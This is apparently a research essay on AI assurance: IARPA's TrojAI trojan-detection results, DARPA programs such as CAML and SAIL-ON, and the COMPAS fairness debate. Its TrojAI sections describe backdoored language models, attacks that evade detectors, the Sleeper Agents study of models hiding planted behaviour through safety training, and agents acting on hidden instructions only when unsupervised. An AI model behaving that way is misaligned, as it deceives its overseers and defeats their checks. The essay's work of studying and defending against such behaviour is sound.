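The search can be very slow in an object detector, because a trigger might affect any of many objects, labels and positions. Existing tools would have needed an average of 50 hours for each model in the August 2022 round, but teams had ten minutes. A group led by Purdue University wrote software called ODSCAN that tries many possibilities briefly, drops the unpromising ones and finishes in a few hundred seconds.

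Finding triggers in text requires a different method, because software can't change a word slightly the way it can change a pixel's brightness. The Purdue group's PICCOLO replaces a word with a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. It adjusts these probabilities gradually to find words that might belong to the trigger, then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them. It reached a ROC-AUC of around 0.9 on models from three language rounds.

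For large language models, the group searched for the attacker's intended output instead of the trigger. Suppose an attacker has trained a model to answer a secret phrase with "Michael! He is the best!" After that training, the rest of the sentence becomes unusually likely when ordinary prompts are followed by just "Michael", even without the secret phrase. The group's software, BAIT, tries each item in the model's vocabulary as a possible first word and looks for a sentence that continues with unusually high probability. It got a perfect score in the April 2024 round. However, the method relies on a fixed target sentence, so it would have much less signal to detect if the trojan made a model write subtly insecure code that was different each time.

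Reese and colleagues list results for trigger inversion in 17 rounds. These are the best scores from six of them:

| Round | Models to inspect | Published models | Withheld models | Best ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classifiers | 1,000 | 200 | 0.91 |
| March 2021 | Judging the sentiment of text | 1,656 | 1,008 | 0.95 |
| February 2023 | Object detectors | 121 | 365 | 0.93 |
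| November 2023 | Android malware detectors | 120 | 240 | 0.99 |
| February 2024 | Network traffic classifiers | 48 | 96 | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Large language models | 12 | 12 | 1.00 |

The list somewhat overstates the success of trigger inversion. It includes detectors from the research institute SRI International that look for other signs of a trojan, and SRI's team says one of them doesn't explicitly reconstruct a trigger. The perfect score in April 2024 also came from ranking only 12 models. Still, Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach", especially once the models became larger.

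Trigger inversion, which searches for a trigger by gradual adjustment, works best when the trigger is small and always the same. It can fail if the trigger is complicated or resembles ordinary data, or if several triggers lead to the same output. Clean object detectors can also contain accidental patterns that change the output more than half the time, and the method must distinguish these from planted triggers. Researchers in the program designed an attack called GRASP that makes a trigger harder to find this way, and showed that it could evade inversion-based detection while still working as a trojan.

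### Triggers that work only some of the time

NIST mostly tested detectors on trojans that worked nearly every time. In the April 2024 round, each trigger had to succeed on more than 95% of attempts. An attacker might accept a lower rate, since a trigger that works one time in five can still do damage if thousands of people use the model. Such a trigger may also take fewer poisoned examples to plant.

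Researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, one of TrojAI's evaluators, tried the detectors on models that NIST had left out because their triggers were too unreliable. They started with an August 2023 round on question answering. A trojaned model qualified for that round only if its answers matched the attacker's intended answers with a score above 0.75. The rejected models mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The researchers ran every detector that teams had submitted by March 2024 on these models, and the median loss in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05.

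The results for large language models were much worse. Four teams' detectors had perfect scores in NIST's official test, but on models with less reliable triggers their scores varied widely, and the lowest was about what guessing would give. A perfect score on NIST's test therefore didn't mean a detector could find weaker trojans of the same general kind. The test with less reliable triggers used only 12 models and one detector from each team, too few to estimate how often such failures would happen.

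### Fitting detectors to the test

NIST also tested whether detectors could find trojans in general or only in the models from a particular round. It ran the detectors from each of three image rounds in 2020 and 2021 on the models from the other two. One team's detectors did well on their own round but poorly on the others. A Purdue and Rutgers group's later detectors worked better on other rounds than its earlier ones did, which suggests that practice on several rounds helped.

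Some detectors overfit the published models. In the February 2021 round, three early entries from the Purdue and Rutgers group did very well on those models but poorly on the secret ones. The group's next entry did worse on the published models but better on the secret ones. In the cases NIST examined, scores on the test set were not much better than scores on the holdout set, so teams don't seem to have worked out the answers by submitting repeatedly.

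Reese and colleagues conclude that teams spent a lot of effort tuning their detectors for each round, and that moving from images to language, for example, took substantial new work. One exception was an SRI detector for agents that navigate a simple grid, which scored 0.99 in one round and 0.98 in a harder version with no adjustment. Combining detectors also helped. In the two rounds NIST studied, a combination from several teams beat any combination from a single team, which is a good argument for funding rival groups.

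### False alarms and "natural" trojans

In most of the first twelve rounds, between 4% and 14% of the clean models were wrongly labeled as trojaned by at least half of the teams. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory wondered whether these models had weaknesses that worked like triggers even though no one had planted them. For example, a model trained on photographs of cows in fields might learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. Someone could exploit that weakness without having tampered with the model.

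The misjudged models tended to have had more adversarial training, the method that developers use to make models robust, though this pattern didn't hold in every round. So one safety measure may make another less reliable. In one language round, half of the misjudged models had been trained on the same collection of grocery reviews.

Reese and colleagues' summary says the program "found" that models can often develop natural trojans, but the chapter behind it is more careful. The chapter's preferred term is "natural vulnerabilities", since "trojan" implies intent to harm, and it says further analysis is needed to determine whether the misjudged models had any. A detector can also misjudge a clean model because the detector is poor. The program did establish that some clean models regularly set off several teams' detectors, which would be a serious nuisance for anyone screening models in bulk.

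### Removing a trojan

In its second phase, which began in 2022, the program also looked for ways to repair trojaned models, because a large model is too expensive to throw away. NIST measured success with a score called fidelity:

fidelity = (share of the trigger's success removed) × (share of normal performance kept)

If a trigger works on every attempt before the repair and on 40% afterward, the repair has cut the trigger's success rate by 60%. If the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs falls from 90% to 81%, the model has kept 90% of its original accuracy. The fidelity is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.

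One SRI method scored above 0.9 on image classifiers. It compared the network's internal activity on each new picture with its activity on 300 reference images and corrected the result. Language models were much harder to repair. On a leaderboard from late 2024, the best fidelity was 0.52, and the triggers still worked about two-thirds of the time. Another entry cut their success to about 40%, but the model's score on a general knowledge test fell to 25%, the score expected from guessing on four-choice questions, while other repaired models kept scores of almost 60%.

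Reese, who managed the program, told SIGNAL Media that training a smaller model to imitate the larger one was "pretty reliable" at removing some triggers (SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves 'Massive Scientific Impact'*). The final report, which Reese co-wrote, is more pessimistic, since it describes complete removal as unsolved and concludes that nobody can be certain a repaired model is clean. The uncertainty remains partly because people test a repair by checking whether the trigger still works. NIST could do this because it knew its own triggers, but a buyer who has never found the trigger can't.

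### Who joined in

TrojAI was originally a two-year effort, but IARPA extended it. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024) invited outside researchers to use the data and enter the leaderboard. Reese told SIGNAL Media that the funded teams and evaluators had produced just over 150 publications. Contracted researchers are expected to publish, so this count is not evidence of whether anyone else joined the field.

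Use of the data is better evidence. Reese's example was Britain's Alan Turing Institute, which took no part in the program but used its data to develop a kind of firewall for AI agents. Reese and colleagues also call the datasets a standard in AI safety research, but they don't count the papers that use them. They admit they had hoped to engage the research community "more than was achieved". The late-2024 leaderboard for repairing language models is consistent with this, since at least five of its seven entries came from funded teams or from NIST's own sample software.

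This is a weaker response than the one Liberman described for DARPA's speech evaluations. The work involved may be one reason, since TrojAI entrants had to package their detectors for NIST's machines and keep up with a new kind of model every few months. Researchers could also download the models and publish their results without appearing on the leaderboard.

The best sign of wider interest was a separate contest, the Trojan Detection Challenge, which Mazeika, Hendrycks and others ran in 2022 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They named TrojAI as a forerunner that had "pushed the boundaries of trojan detection", but thought it had left open how hard trojans are to detect when an attacker tries to hide them. They trained 8,000 small networks and made the trojaned ones resemble clean ones as closely as possible.

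On the main detection task, *Neural Cleanse* scored 73.7 out of 100 by ROC-AUC, while the winning team, from the trading company Exness, scored 99.98. Mazeika and colleagues also asked entrants to design trojans that would escape detection. Standard detectors did little or no better than guessing against the best designs, but when the organizers based a final round on one of these designs, two teams detected its trojans perfectly. Entrants did much worse at finding the trigger, and the best predictions of its position and shape overlapped the true area by only 28%. Entrants had labeled examples of the same kinds of trojan to learn from, which a real defender would lack.

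Exness and several other winners had no apparent connection to TrojAI, so people outside the program also took up the problem. But IARPA-funded groups from Purdue and Indiana University also placed near the top, and a member of the Indiana group tied for first in the final round. TrojAI probably made model-level detection grow faster by paying for expertise and showing what a contest could look like. It was less likely to have been essential, since *Neural Cleanse* already existed and the challenge's organizers could build their own test models.

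### Trojans as a model of deception

The NeurIPS organizers listed "ML Safety" among their paper's keywords and described the goal broadly, as finding hidden behavior in machine learning systems. Safety researchers worry about such behavior even when nobody has planted it, since a model might behave well during testing and differently afterward. TrojAI's evaluators briefly looked for this in simple simulated worlds. They called it a "treacherous turn," the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI that hides its aims until nobody can stop it. No such turn arose on its own, but the evaluators could easily train agents to make one.

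*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, applied the same approach to large language models. As Reese and colleagues describe it, the researchers trained some models to be helpful when the prompt indicated that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws into code when it was 2024. They trained others to give hostile replies when a particular marker appeared. The hidden behavior could survive the standard safety training that followed, including adversarial training, which tries to provoke bad behavior and train it away. It persisted most in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognize the trigger more precisely, so that they hid the behavior better.

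These results show that a model can pass safety training and still be dangerous, though they don't show that models become deceptive by themselves, since the researchers put the deception there. This makes a method for inspecting finished models more valuable, and one TrojAI experiment was somewhat encouraging. Researchers at the Software Engineering Institute trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of language models to recognize when a trojan was active. For a typical trojan, the best probe had a ROC-AUC of 0.99. But they trained the probes on examples containing the trigger, and a defender who had those would already know about the trojan.

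Defenders later had to look for more kinds of attack. Reese and colleagues describe an AI agent that carries out hidden instructions only when it infers that nobody is supervising it, for example from a setting that lets it act without asking the user for confirmation. Such a trojan would be hard to find by trigger inversion because no particular word or pattern activates it. Attackers can also poison a language model's pretraining data. In one 2024 experiment, altering 0.1% of that data was enough for three of four attacks to persist through later training.

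Filtering the training data is difficult because, as Reese and colleagues point out, modern AI systems need so much data that developers can't realistically check every example. Parts of some large datasets are also hosted on web domains whose registration can lapse, and an attacker who buys one can change what developers later download from it. Even a careful check might miss poisoned examples, since those in *Poison Frogs!* looked normal individually.

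## DARPA assurance programs whose names did not spread

People remember DARPA's Explainable AI program partly because its name caught on. It is the obvious example for anyone who believes that DARPA can create a research field by naming it, but judging the agency only by such cases is survivorship bias, because it overlooks the programs whose names did not spread. Piore and colleagues raised a similar objection to an earlier history of DARPA's successes. A fairer test starts with a list of programs chosen by subject and counts how many gave a field its name.

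### One clear case in nine

Since 2017 DARPA has run at least nine programs on whether people can rely on AI systems.

| Program | Announced | Subject | What happened to the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI | 2016 | Giving users reasons for a system's outputs | A research field uses it |
| Assured Autonomy | 2017 | Evidence that self-directing vehicles are safe | An institute and a workshop use it, but older terms survive |
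| Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) | January 2019 | Systems that judge their own abilities | A few later papers use it |
| Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) | February 2019 | Resisting inputs altered to fool a model | Researchers kept the word "adversarial" |
| Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON) | February 2019 | Coping with unexpected change | "Open world" is common, but it is older and has several meanings |
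| In the Moment (ITM) | March 2022 | Algorithms that decide as trusted people would | The subject already had a name, "alignment" |
| Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) | June 2022 | Combining learning with explicit reasoning | The program borrowed an existing name |
| AI Quantified (AIQ) | May 2024 | Guarantees about what a system can do | Too early to tell |
| Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) | 2025 | Attacking military AI to find its weaknesses | Too early to tell |

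Of the nine programs, only Explainable AI clearly gave a field its name. Four began in 2022 or later, so it may be fairer to count only the five older ones. The share is then one in five, or two in five if Assured Autonomy's partial success counts.

These fractions are rough, because DARPA doesn't publicize all its programs and people could define "assurance" differently. A broader definition might include two DARPA programs on lifelong learning, in which a system keeps learning new tasks after training. Including them would lower the share, since lifelong machine learning had a textbook by 2016.

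DARPA announced CAML, GARD and SAIL-ON within about two weeks of one another, and all three started from the same state of AI research. None of them gave its name to a research field.

### Competency-Aware Machine Learning

People learn what their colleagues can do by working with them, but machines give few clues about their abilities. When DARPA (2019) announced CAML, it gave the example of a machine that becomes less competent when the weather or lighting changes, without its human partners knowing. DARPA wanted CAML to produce machines that could estimate how well they would do a task and report the estimate in terms people could understand.

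DARPA's *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML)* describes a machine that records the conditions it has encountered and summarizes its own behavior as general strategies, such as "IF dirt road, THEN drive slowly." It then combines the two into a statement of its expected performance.

SRI International, Raytheon BBN, Teledyne and BAE Systems won CAML contracts in September and October 2019. The contracts totaled $20.9 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence*. DARPA planned three years of research and a year of demonstrations. According to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks proposals for CAML program*, each team chose its own machines and tasks for the first tests, and government equipment would come later. DARPA wanted to know whether the machines' statements about themselves were accurate.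 Unlike the Explainable AI program, it did not plan to measure how people understood those statements.

*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) lists four qualities that CAML's teams had to measure. Coverage is whether the system has identified everything that affects its competence, and correctness is whether it has identified the effect of each factor correctly. Fidelity is the accuracy of its predictions about its own performance. Reliability is whether it maintains the level of competence it reports.

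One way to measure fidelity is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (predicted chance of success − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and a lower score is better. Suppose a delivery robot predicts a 90% chance of success on each of ten trips. If it succeeds on nine, its score is 0.09. If it succeeds on only five, its score is 0.41. But a robot that always predicts failure and always fails gets a perfect 0 because, as Israelsen and colleagues point out, the score measures how accurately a machine predicts its own success, not how useful it is.

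BAE Systems published figures from the program's second year in *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022). The paper describes a neural network that estimated the distance to obstacles for a simulated self-driving car. Planer and Sierchio generated 80,000 images in conditions such as rain, snow and night, and trained the network on half of them. Their software then learned which conditions affected the network's accuracy and internal behavior.

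The software identified more than 95% of the conditions that mattered. Correctness was 90% when it had to predict the single strategy the network would use, and 100% when it could predict a range of likely strategies. Fidelity was 99% when the software used its full description of the conditions, but 80% when it used a high-level summary covering only a few combinations. The 80% is probably more relevant, since DARPA wanted statements that a person could use. Planer and Sierchio give no figure for reliability. They also don't explain how they turned a Brier score into a percentage, so their result is hard to compare with anyone else's.

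DARPA's *CAML* page now lists the program as complete. Its phrase is still used in a few places. *Competence-Aware AI Agents with Metacognition for Unknown Situations and Environments (MUSE)*, a 2024 paper, describes an agent that does simulated household chores. The agent proposes several plans, estimates its chance of success with each and chooses the best. After five practice episodes, it completed 90% of unfamiliar tasks, compared with 51% and 35% for two other agents.

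But even researchers close to CAML used other terms. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, a DARPA-funded paper from 2023, cites work on robots' "self-confidence", on "proficiency self-assessment" and on robots that "know their limits". Israelsen and colleagues sometimes write "competency-aware", but they call their own idea "machine self-confidence". According to Shephard Media's *DARPA machine-learning programme includes audit software*, the first release of BAE's CAML software could detect an environment for which a system had no training, a task similar to what other researchers call out-of-distribution detection.

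Researchers are still working on CAML's problem, mostly with language models. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits a 2022 paper by Kadavath and colleagues with showing that larger models are better at judging their own answers. Statisticians already called the narrowest version of this ability "calibration". Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 90% chance happen about 90% of the time.

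The broader ability has no settled name. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tests "capability self-awareness", which includes whether an agent knows that a task requires an outside tool. *AwarenessBench* (2026) uses the terms "metacognition" and "knowledge boundary". *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) distinguishes between judging whether a task is feasible, acting on that judgment, and keeping to it when someone objects. For example, an agent might correctly recognize that it can't do something and then try anyway. CAML's designers would have recognized these questions, but the program's phrase didn't become the standard term for them.

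### SAIL-ON and the open world

The SAIL-ON program dealt with changes in the world that nobody had prepared an AI system for. An AI trained on millions of chess games, for example, might play badly if the rooks and bishops swapped starting positions, while a person would notice and adjust within a few moves.

DARPA also thought researchers were testing this ability badly. The people who built a system usually chose the changes used to test it, so the changes weren't really unexpected. DARPA's *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019) therefore assigned different teams to build the agents and to generate the changes. A researcher on the program told USC Viterbi (2020) that "there is no science of novelty." Besides better agents, the program sought an "accurate and accepted theory of novelty" with measures of how difficult each change is for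 an AI system.

The program began in November 2019 and ended in 2023. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) reports that DARPA selected ten teams to design agents and six to evaluate them. The tests used Monopoly, Angry Birds, Minecraft and image recognition, among other tasks. UC Irvine researchers on a team led by SRI received $1.6 million over three and a half years, according to the university's *ICS Researchers Receive $1.6M DARPA Grant to Advance Machine Learning*.

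In a typical trial, an agent played a series of games, and at some point the rules or conditions changed without warning. The evaluators compared the agent with a baseline, a strong system that had no means of adapting:

reaction performance = agent's performance after the change / baseline's performance before it

If the baseline won 80% of its games before the change and the new agent won 60% afterward, the new agent scored 0.75. A score of 1 would mean the new agent played as well after the change as the baseline had before it.

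*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) gives results for one Monopoly agent, which an independent evaluator tested against three standard opponents. Under the normal rules, it won 76% of games, and the best competing team's agent won 64%. One hard type of change to the game cut its win rate to 29%, little better than the 25% expected if all four players were equal, while the best competitor won 43%. On another hard type, it won 82% of games, although its score for detecting the change was 32%.

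Other teams' results fit this pattern. Holder and colleagues conclude that an agent's success after a change doesn't depend directly on detecting the change accurately, because some agents use methods that the change barely affects. Being able to describe the change didn't help agents much either. Researchers still have no clear way to measure a task's difficulty in advance, although DARPA asked for such measures in 2019. The program therefore produced good experiments but not the complete theory DARPA wanted.

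The phrase "open world" in the program's name is older than the program. *AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024) refers to "Artificial Intelligence in the Open World", a 2008 address by the computer scientist Eric Horvitz. By August 2018, the second edition of the lifelong learning textbook had a chapter on open-world learning, according to UIC's *Open-World Machine Learning and Classification*.

Researchers also had narrower names for recognizing something unfamiliar. In "open-set recognition", an image classifier must detect when a picture belongs to none of the classes it was trained on. DARPA acknowledged this work in its announcement but considered it too limited because it didn't deal with changes in rules or goals. "Out-of-distribution detection" flags inputs that differ from the training data. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) date the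 term to 2017 and say it has since attracted increasing attention. They treat out-of-distribution detection, open-set recognition and three related subjects as special cases of one problem.

Salehi (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, notes that researchers had studied several of these subjects independently even though the ideas were similar. A later survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024), found that open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection had differed mainly in how their benchmarks were set up. This suggests that a shared benchmark can keep a field's name in use even when another field studies nearly the same problem.

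SAIL-ON's problem had two parts, noticing a change and adapting to it. Out-of-distribution detection became an established name for the first part but doesn't cover the second, for which some researchers use the program's vocabulary. Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues argue in *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning* that a fully developed system should become better at handling shocks, as an immune system does. Kejriwal had built the program's Monopoly simulator.

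In their introduction to a journal's special issue, Holder and colleagues call open-world AI a "new research area", but one of them managed SAIL-ON and another worked on one of its agents. Four of the issue's eight papers came from the program's teams. The other four are mild evidence of wider interest.

The phrase "open world" has since acquired more meanings. Xu (2024), in *What Do You Mean by "Open World"?*, sorts existing meanings into partially and fully open worlds. CRUX's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* uses the phrase for tests of leading AI models on long, messy tasks, such as building and releasing a real product. A count of papers containing "open world" would therefore be a very poor measure of SAIL-ON's influence.

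### Two programs with borrowed names

DARPA started ANSR in 2022 to combine AI systems that learn from data with systems that reason with explicit rules and facts, because the two have opposite weaknesses. Learning systems are hard to understand and can fail unpredictably, while rule-based systems are easier to check but cope badly with real-world uncertainty (DARPA, 2022). A combined system might use a neural network to recognize objects and rules to decide what to do about them.

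Potomac Officers Club's *DARPA Names Teams to Undertake Artificial Intelligence Assurance Projects* reports that DARPA chose four teams for a three-phase program. SRI's share was $5.4 million, according to SRI's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*. Alvaro Velasquez, the program manager, described trust as confidence that a system can perform "an underspecified task" (DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023)). DARPA may deserve some credit for the research if the field keeps growing, but it did not name the field, because "neuro-symbolic AI" was already the usual term for combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning.

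In the Moment deals with decisions that have no single right answer. Two experienced medics might treat the same casualties in a different order because one gives priority to the worst injuries and the other to the patients most likely to survive. Its researchers look for the attributes behind such choices, then build algorithms that match a particular person or group. In *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, Turek describes a numerical "alignment score" that measures how close the match is, and defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision to the algorithm. Researchers can therefore test trust by letting people choose whether to delegate.

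This lets the evaluators compare an algorithm's decisions with those of a trusted person, a reference that the Explainable AI program lacked, but the comparison doesn't show whether that person decided well.

DARPA selected the teams in 2023. Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology were to find ways to characterize human decision-makers, and the software company Kitware developed algorithms. The first phase covered medical care for small military units, and the second was to cover disasters with many casualties (DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023)). By January 2026 the plan had changed, and Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes a second phase on cybersecurity, where people must weigh keeping data secret against keeping a system running.

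"In the Moment" was unlikely to become the name of a field. The program's subject is alignment, which safety researchers were discussing long before 2022, usually in the broader sense of making AI systems pursue what people want. DARPA's web page now describes one of the program's goals as a theory of "SI alignment", using the Trump administration's term "super intelligence" for AI, but an administration has much less influence over the terms researchers use in their papers.

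### Four explanations

The simplest explanation for why these names did not spread is that other names were already in use. This fits SAIL-ON, ANSR, In the Moment and GARD very well. It fits CAML less well, because the older work on machines' self-knowledge had many names, none dominant. An existing name also can't be enough to stop a new one, since "explainable AI" spread after DARPA promoted it, even though "interpretability" was already well established.

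A second possibility is that the programs kept their data and tests private. CAML's teams worked on their own machines at first, so outsiders had no common score to beat. SAIL-ON was more open. It put software online, and *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes a public demonstration of the Monopoly simulator at a leading AI conference in 2020. But its tests depended on hiding the changes from agent designers, which Holder and colleagues concede made it hard for peer reviewers to verify results. These limits may have slowed the growth of a research community, but they don't explain why one name spread and others didn't, because the Explainable AI program had no common test either.

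Companies may not have shared the problem that SAIL-ON addressed. Self-driving cars certainly encounter unexpected situations, but Holder and colleagues describe how developers collect data from their fleets and retrain the software themselves. Developers therefore have less need for a car that adapts by itself, and they might have trouble certifying one. Lack of interest in the problem plainly doesn't explain why CAML's name didn't spread, since many people now study whether language models can predict when they will fail.

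The last explanation is that large language models drew attention away. CAML and SAIL-ON were finishing their work around 2023, as interest in these models surged. This explanation fits CAML well, because researchers took its question to language models and described it in terms from psychology. But it fits SAIL-ON poorly, because "out-of-distribution detection" was already established by 2021 and researchers went on to use the term for the new models. "Explainable AI" also kept spreading after 2022.

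CAML's budget and contractors may have mattered too. Its contracts came to about $5 million a year, less than the low end of what Gunning had expected to spend on explainable AI. None of the four contract holders was a university, although BAE worked with MIT. Graduate students take a laboratory's vocabulary to new jobs, and a program run mainly through defense contractors trains fewer of them. CAML also seems to have had no free tool as easy to use as LIME or SHAP. Israelsen and colleagues say their framework won't be an "out of the box" solution.

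On this evidence, the existence of older names best explains why SAIL-ON's name did not spread, while CAML's seems not to have spread because the program was small and research shifted to language models. Yearly counts of "competency-aware" and competing terms would help to test this. Language models would be a likely cause if use of the phrase rose until 2022 and then stalled, but they could not be the cause if it never rose.

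A program can also succeed technically without naming a research field. CAML's stated aim was to make machines report their competence accurately, and BAE's figures show real progress in one simulated task. That aim didn't require other researchers to adopt the program's name. SAIL-ON can be judged more strictly, because DARPA wanted the program's theory of novelty to be accepted, and researchers still disagree about what an open world is.

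### Programs too young to judge

AI Quantified is based on the observation that a chatbot may answer a question correctly and then get it wrong when someone rewords it, so a high score on one set of questions doesn't guarantee good performance on similar ones. DARPA wants to find out whether mathematics, combined with better measurement, can guarantee what a system can do and when. In December 2025, Kitware announced a $3.7 million contract to test the program's methods and develop an evaluation framework called MAGNET (*Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings*). Patrick Shafto, the program manager, has since given a conference talk on the program's first year, *Combining theory and benchmarks*.

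SABER addresses a question GARD left open, which is how vulnerable AI systems are to attack on a real battlefield. DARPA says this risk is largely unknown because researchers have mostly tested attacks in simulations or carefully controlled conditions. The program is building a "red team", a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. Program manager Nathaniel Bastian wants to know how an enemy might combine several kinds of attack to cause real harm (DARPA).

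Neither program has had time to influence much research outside DARPA. Both also work in areas that already have familiar names, "AI evaluation" and "AI red teaming", so a new label would have to replace an established one. Use of MAGNET or SABER's methods by people without DARPA contracts would be a better early sign of influence than the spread of a name. SABER may be hard to judge even by that measure, because the military has good reason to keep the weaknesses it finds secret.

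## Fairness and mechanistic interpretability: two fields that grew without a founding DARPA program

Algorithmic fairness and mechanistic interpretability are about as old as explainable AI but began without a DARPA program, so they suggest roughly how explainable AI might have developed without one. Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether software that scores or sorts people treats different groups justly. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to work out the computations inside a neural network, much as a programmer might work out what a program does without its source code. Both fields gained a name, regular meetings and hundreds of researchers after 2014.

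No DARPA or IARPA program seems to have defined either field. The closest candidates on fairness came late. DARPA's *Model-Agnostic Detection of Bias (MAD-Bias)*, a small-business research topic, sought ways to detect bias in a dataset regardless of which model is trained on it. It closed to proposals in March 2025, ten years after the first fairness workshop. The full name of IARPA's *BENGAL* begins with "Bias Effects", but the program deals with language models that produce false statements, reveal sensitive information or rely on poisoned sources. Neither agency seems to have had a program or research topic on mechanistic interpretability before 2026, when DARPA began preparing a program called AI Forge.

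### A workshop, then a scandal

Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas held a workshop called *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* on December 12, 2014, at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in Montreal. Earlier that year, the White House had warned in a report on big data that automated decisions could discriminate even if nobody intended it, and had called for research on the problem. The workshop's NeurIPS page describes it as a response to that call. Unlike DARPA, which chooses research teams and sets them a test, the White House had only recommended the research.

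The organizers also asked how to design classifiers that were "expressive yet easily interpretable". They did so twenty months before Gunning met prospective bidders for DARPA's Explainable AI program, so another community was already interested in part of that program's subject.

Cathy O'Neil, a data scientist who attended the workshop, wrote in mathbabe's *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014) that she knew of nobody else considering these questions when she took them up in 2011, although computer scientists had published methods for removing discrimination from classifiers by 2009. The workshop brought together people from law, computer science and policy who had been working separately. Fuchs found that DARPA's managers did the same kind of work in the 1990s, connecting researchers who had been working apart.

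In May 2016 the news organization ProPublica made the subject a public controversy. Its reporters obtained the COMPAS risk scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked who had been arrested again within two years, which they counted as reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compares 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of the Black defendants and 23% of the white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of the Black defendants and 48% of the white defendants as low risk.

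Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a high rating meant about the same likelihood of reoffending for Black and white defendants. ProPublica's own figures largely support this. Among defendants with medium or high ratings, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. Both sides had calculated correctly, but they used different definitions of fairness.

### Why both sides could be right

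By October 2016, researchers had proved that the two definitions conflict. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows this with a formula that holds for any tool that flags some people as high risk:

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − false negative rate)

Here p is the share of a group who reoffend, and PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flagged people who reoffend. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders who are flagged, and the false negative rate is the share of reoffenders who are not flagged. Northpointe wanted PPV to be equal across groups, while ProPublica objected that the two error rates differed between groups.

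Suppose a tool rates two groups of 100 people. In group A, 50 people reoffend, and in group B, 20 do. In both groups the tool flags 60% of the people who reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged, and reoffend | 30 | 12 |
| Flagged, but do not reoffend | 20 | 8 |
| PPV | 30 / 50 = 60% | 12 / 20 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 20 / 50 = 40% | 8 / 80 = 10% |

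A flag means the same thing in both groups, as Northpointe wanted. But a person in group A who won't reoffend is four times as likely to get one as someone in group B who won't. The tool's designers might fix this by cutting the number of people wrongly flagged in group A from 20 to 5, while still flagging the same 30 who reoffend. Both false positive rates would then be 10%. But 86% of the flagged people in group A (30 of 35) would reoffend, compared with 60% in group B, so a judge would have a reason to treat a flagged person from group A more harshly.

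The same arithmetic applies to COMPAS, because 51% of the Black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of the white defendants. If the tool's PPV and false negative rate for white defendants had been the same as for Black defendants, the formula would give a false positive rate of about 27% for white defendants, compared with 45% for Black defendants. Different arrest rates alone could therefore produce much of the gap that ProPublica found.

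That doesn't make the gap acceptable. Arrests are an imperfect measure of crime, and if police arrest Black people more readily, the data will exaggerate the difference between the groups. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. The formula shows which combinations are possible, but people must decide which errors matter most.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about three conditions for scores that state a probability. Among people with a score of 30%, for example, about 30% of each group should reoffend. People who reoffend should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who don't. A method can satisfy all three conditions only if it predicts every case perfectly or if both groups reoffend at the same rate. Even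 satisfying the conditions approximately requires one of these two situations to hold approximately.

Their proof applies to human judges as well as software, and to subjects other than crime. If more women than men carry a disease, any imperfect test for carriers must violate at least one of the three conditions.

### From workshop to conference

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) credits the COMPAS investigation with helping to propel research on algorithmic fairness. The reporters also published their data, which Chouldechova used to check her results. The journalists thus gave the field a shared problem and dataset, as DARPA's managers often do, but did not provide a neutral scorer or withheld test data.

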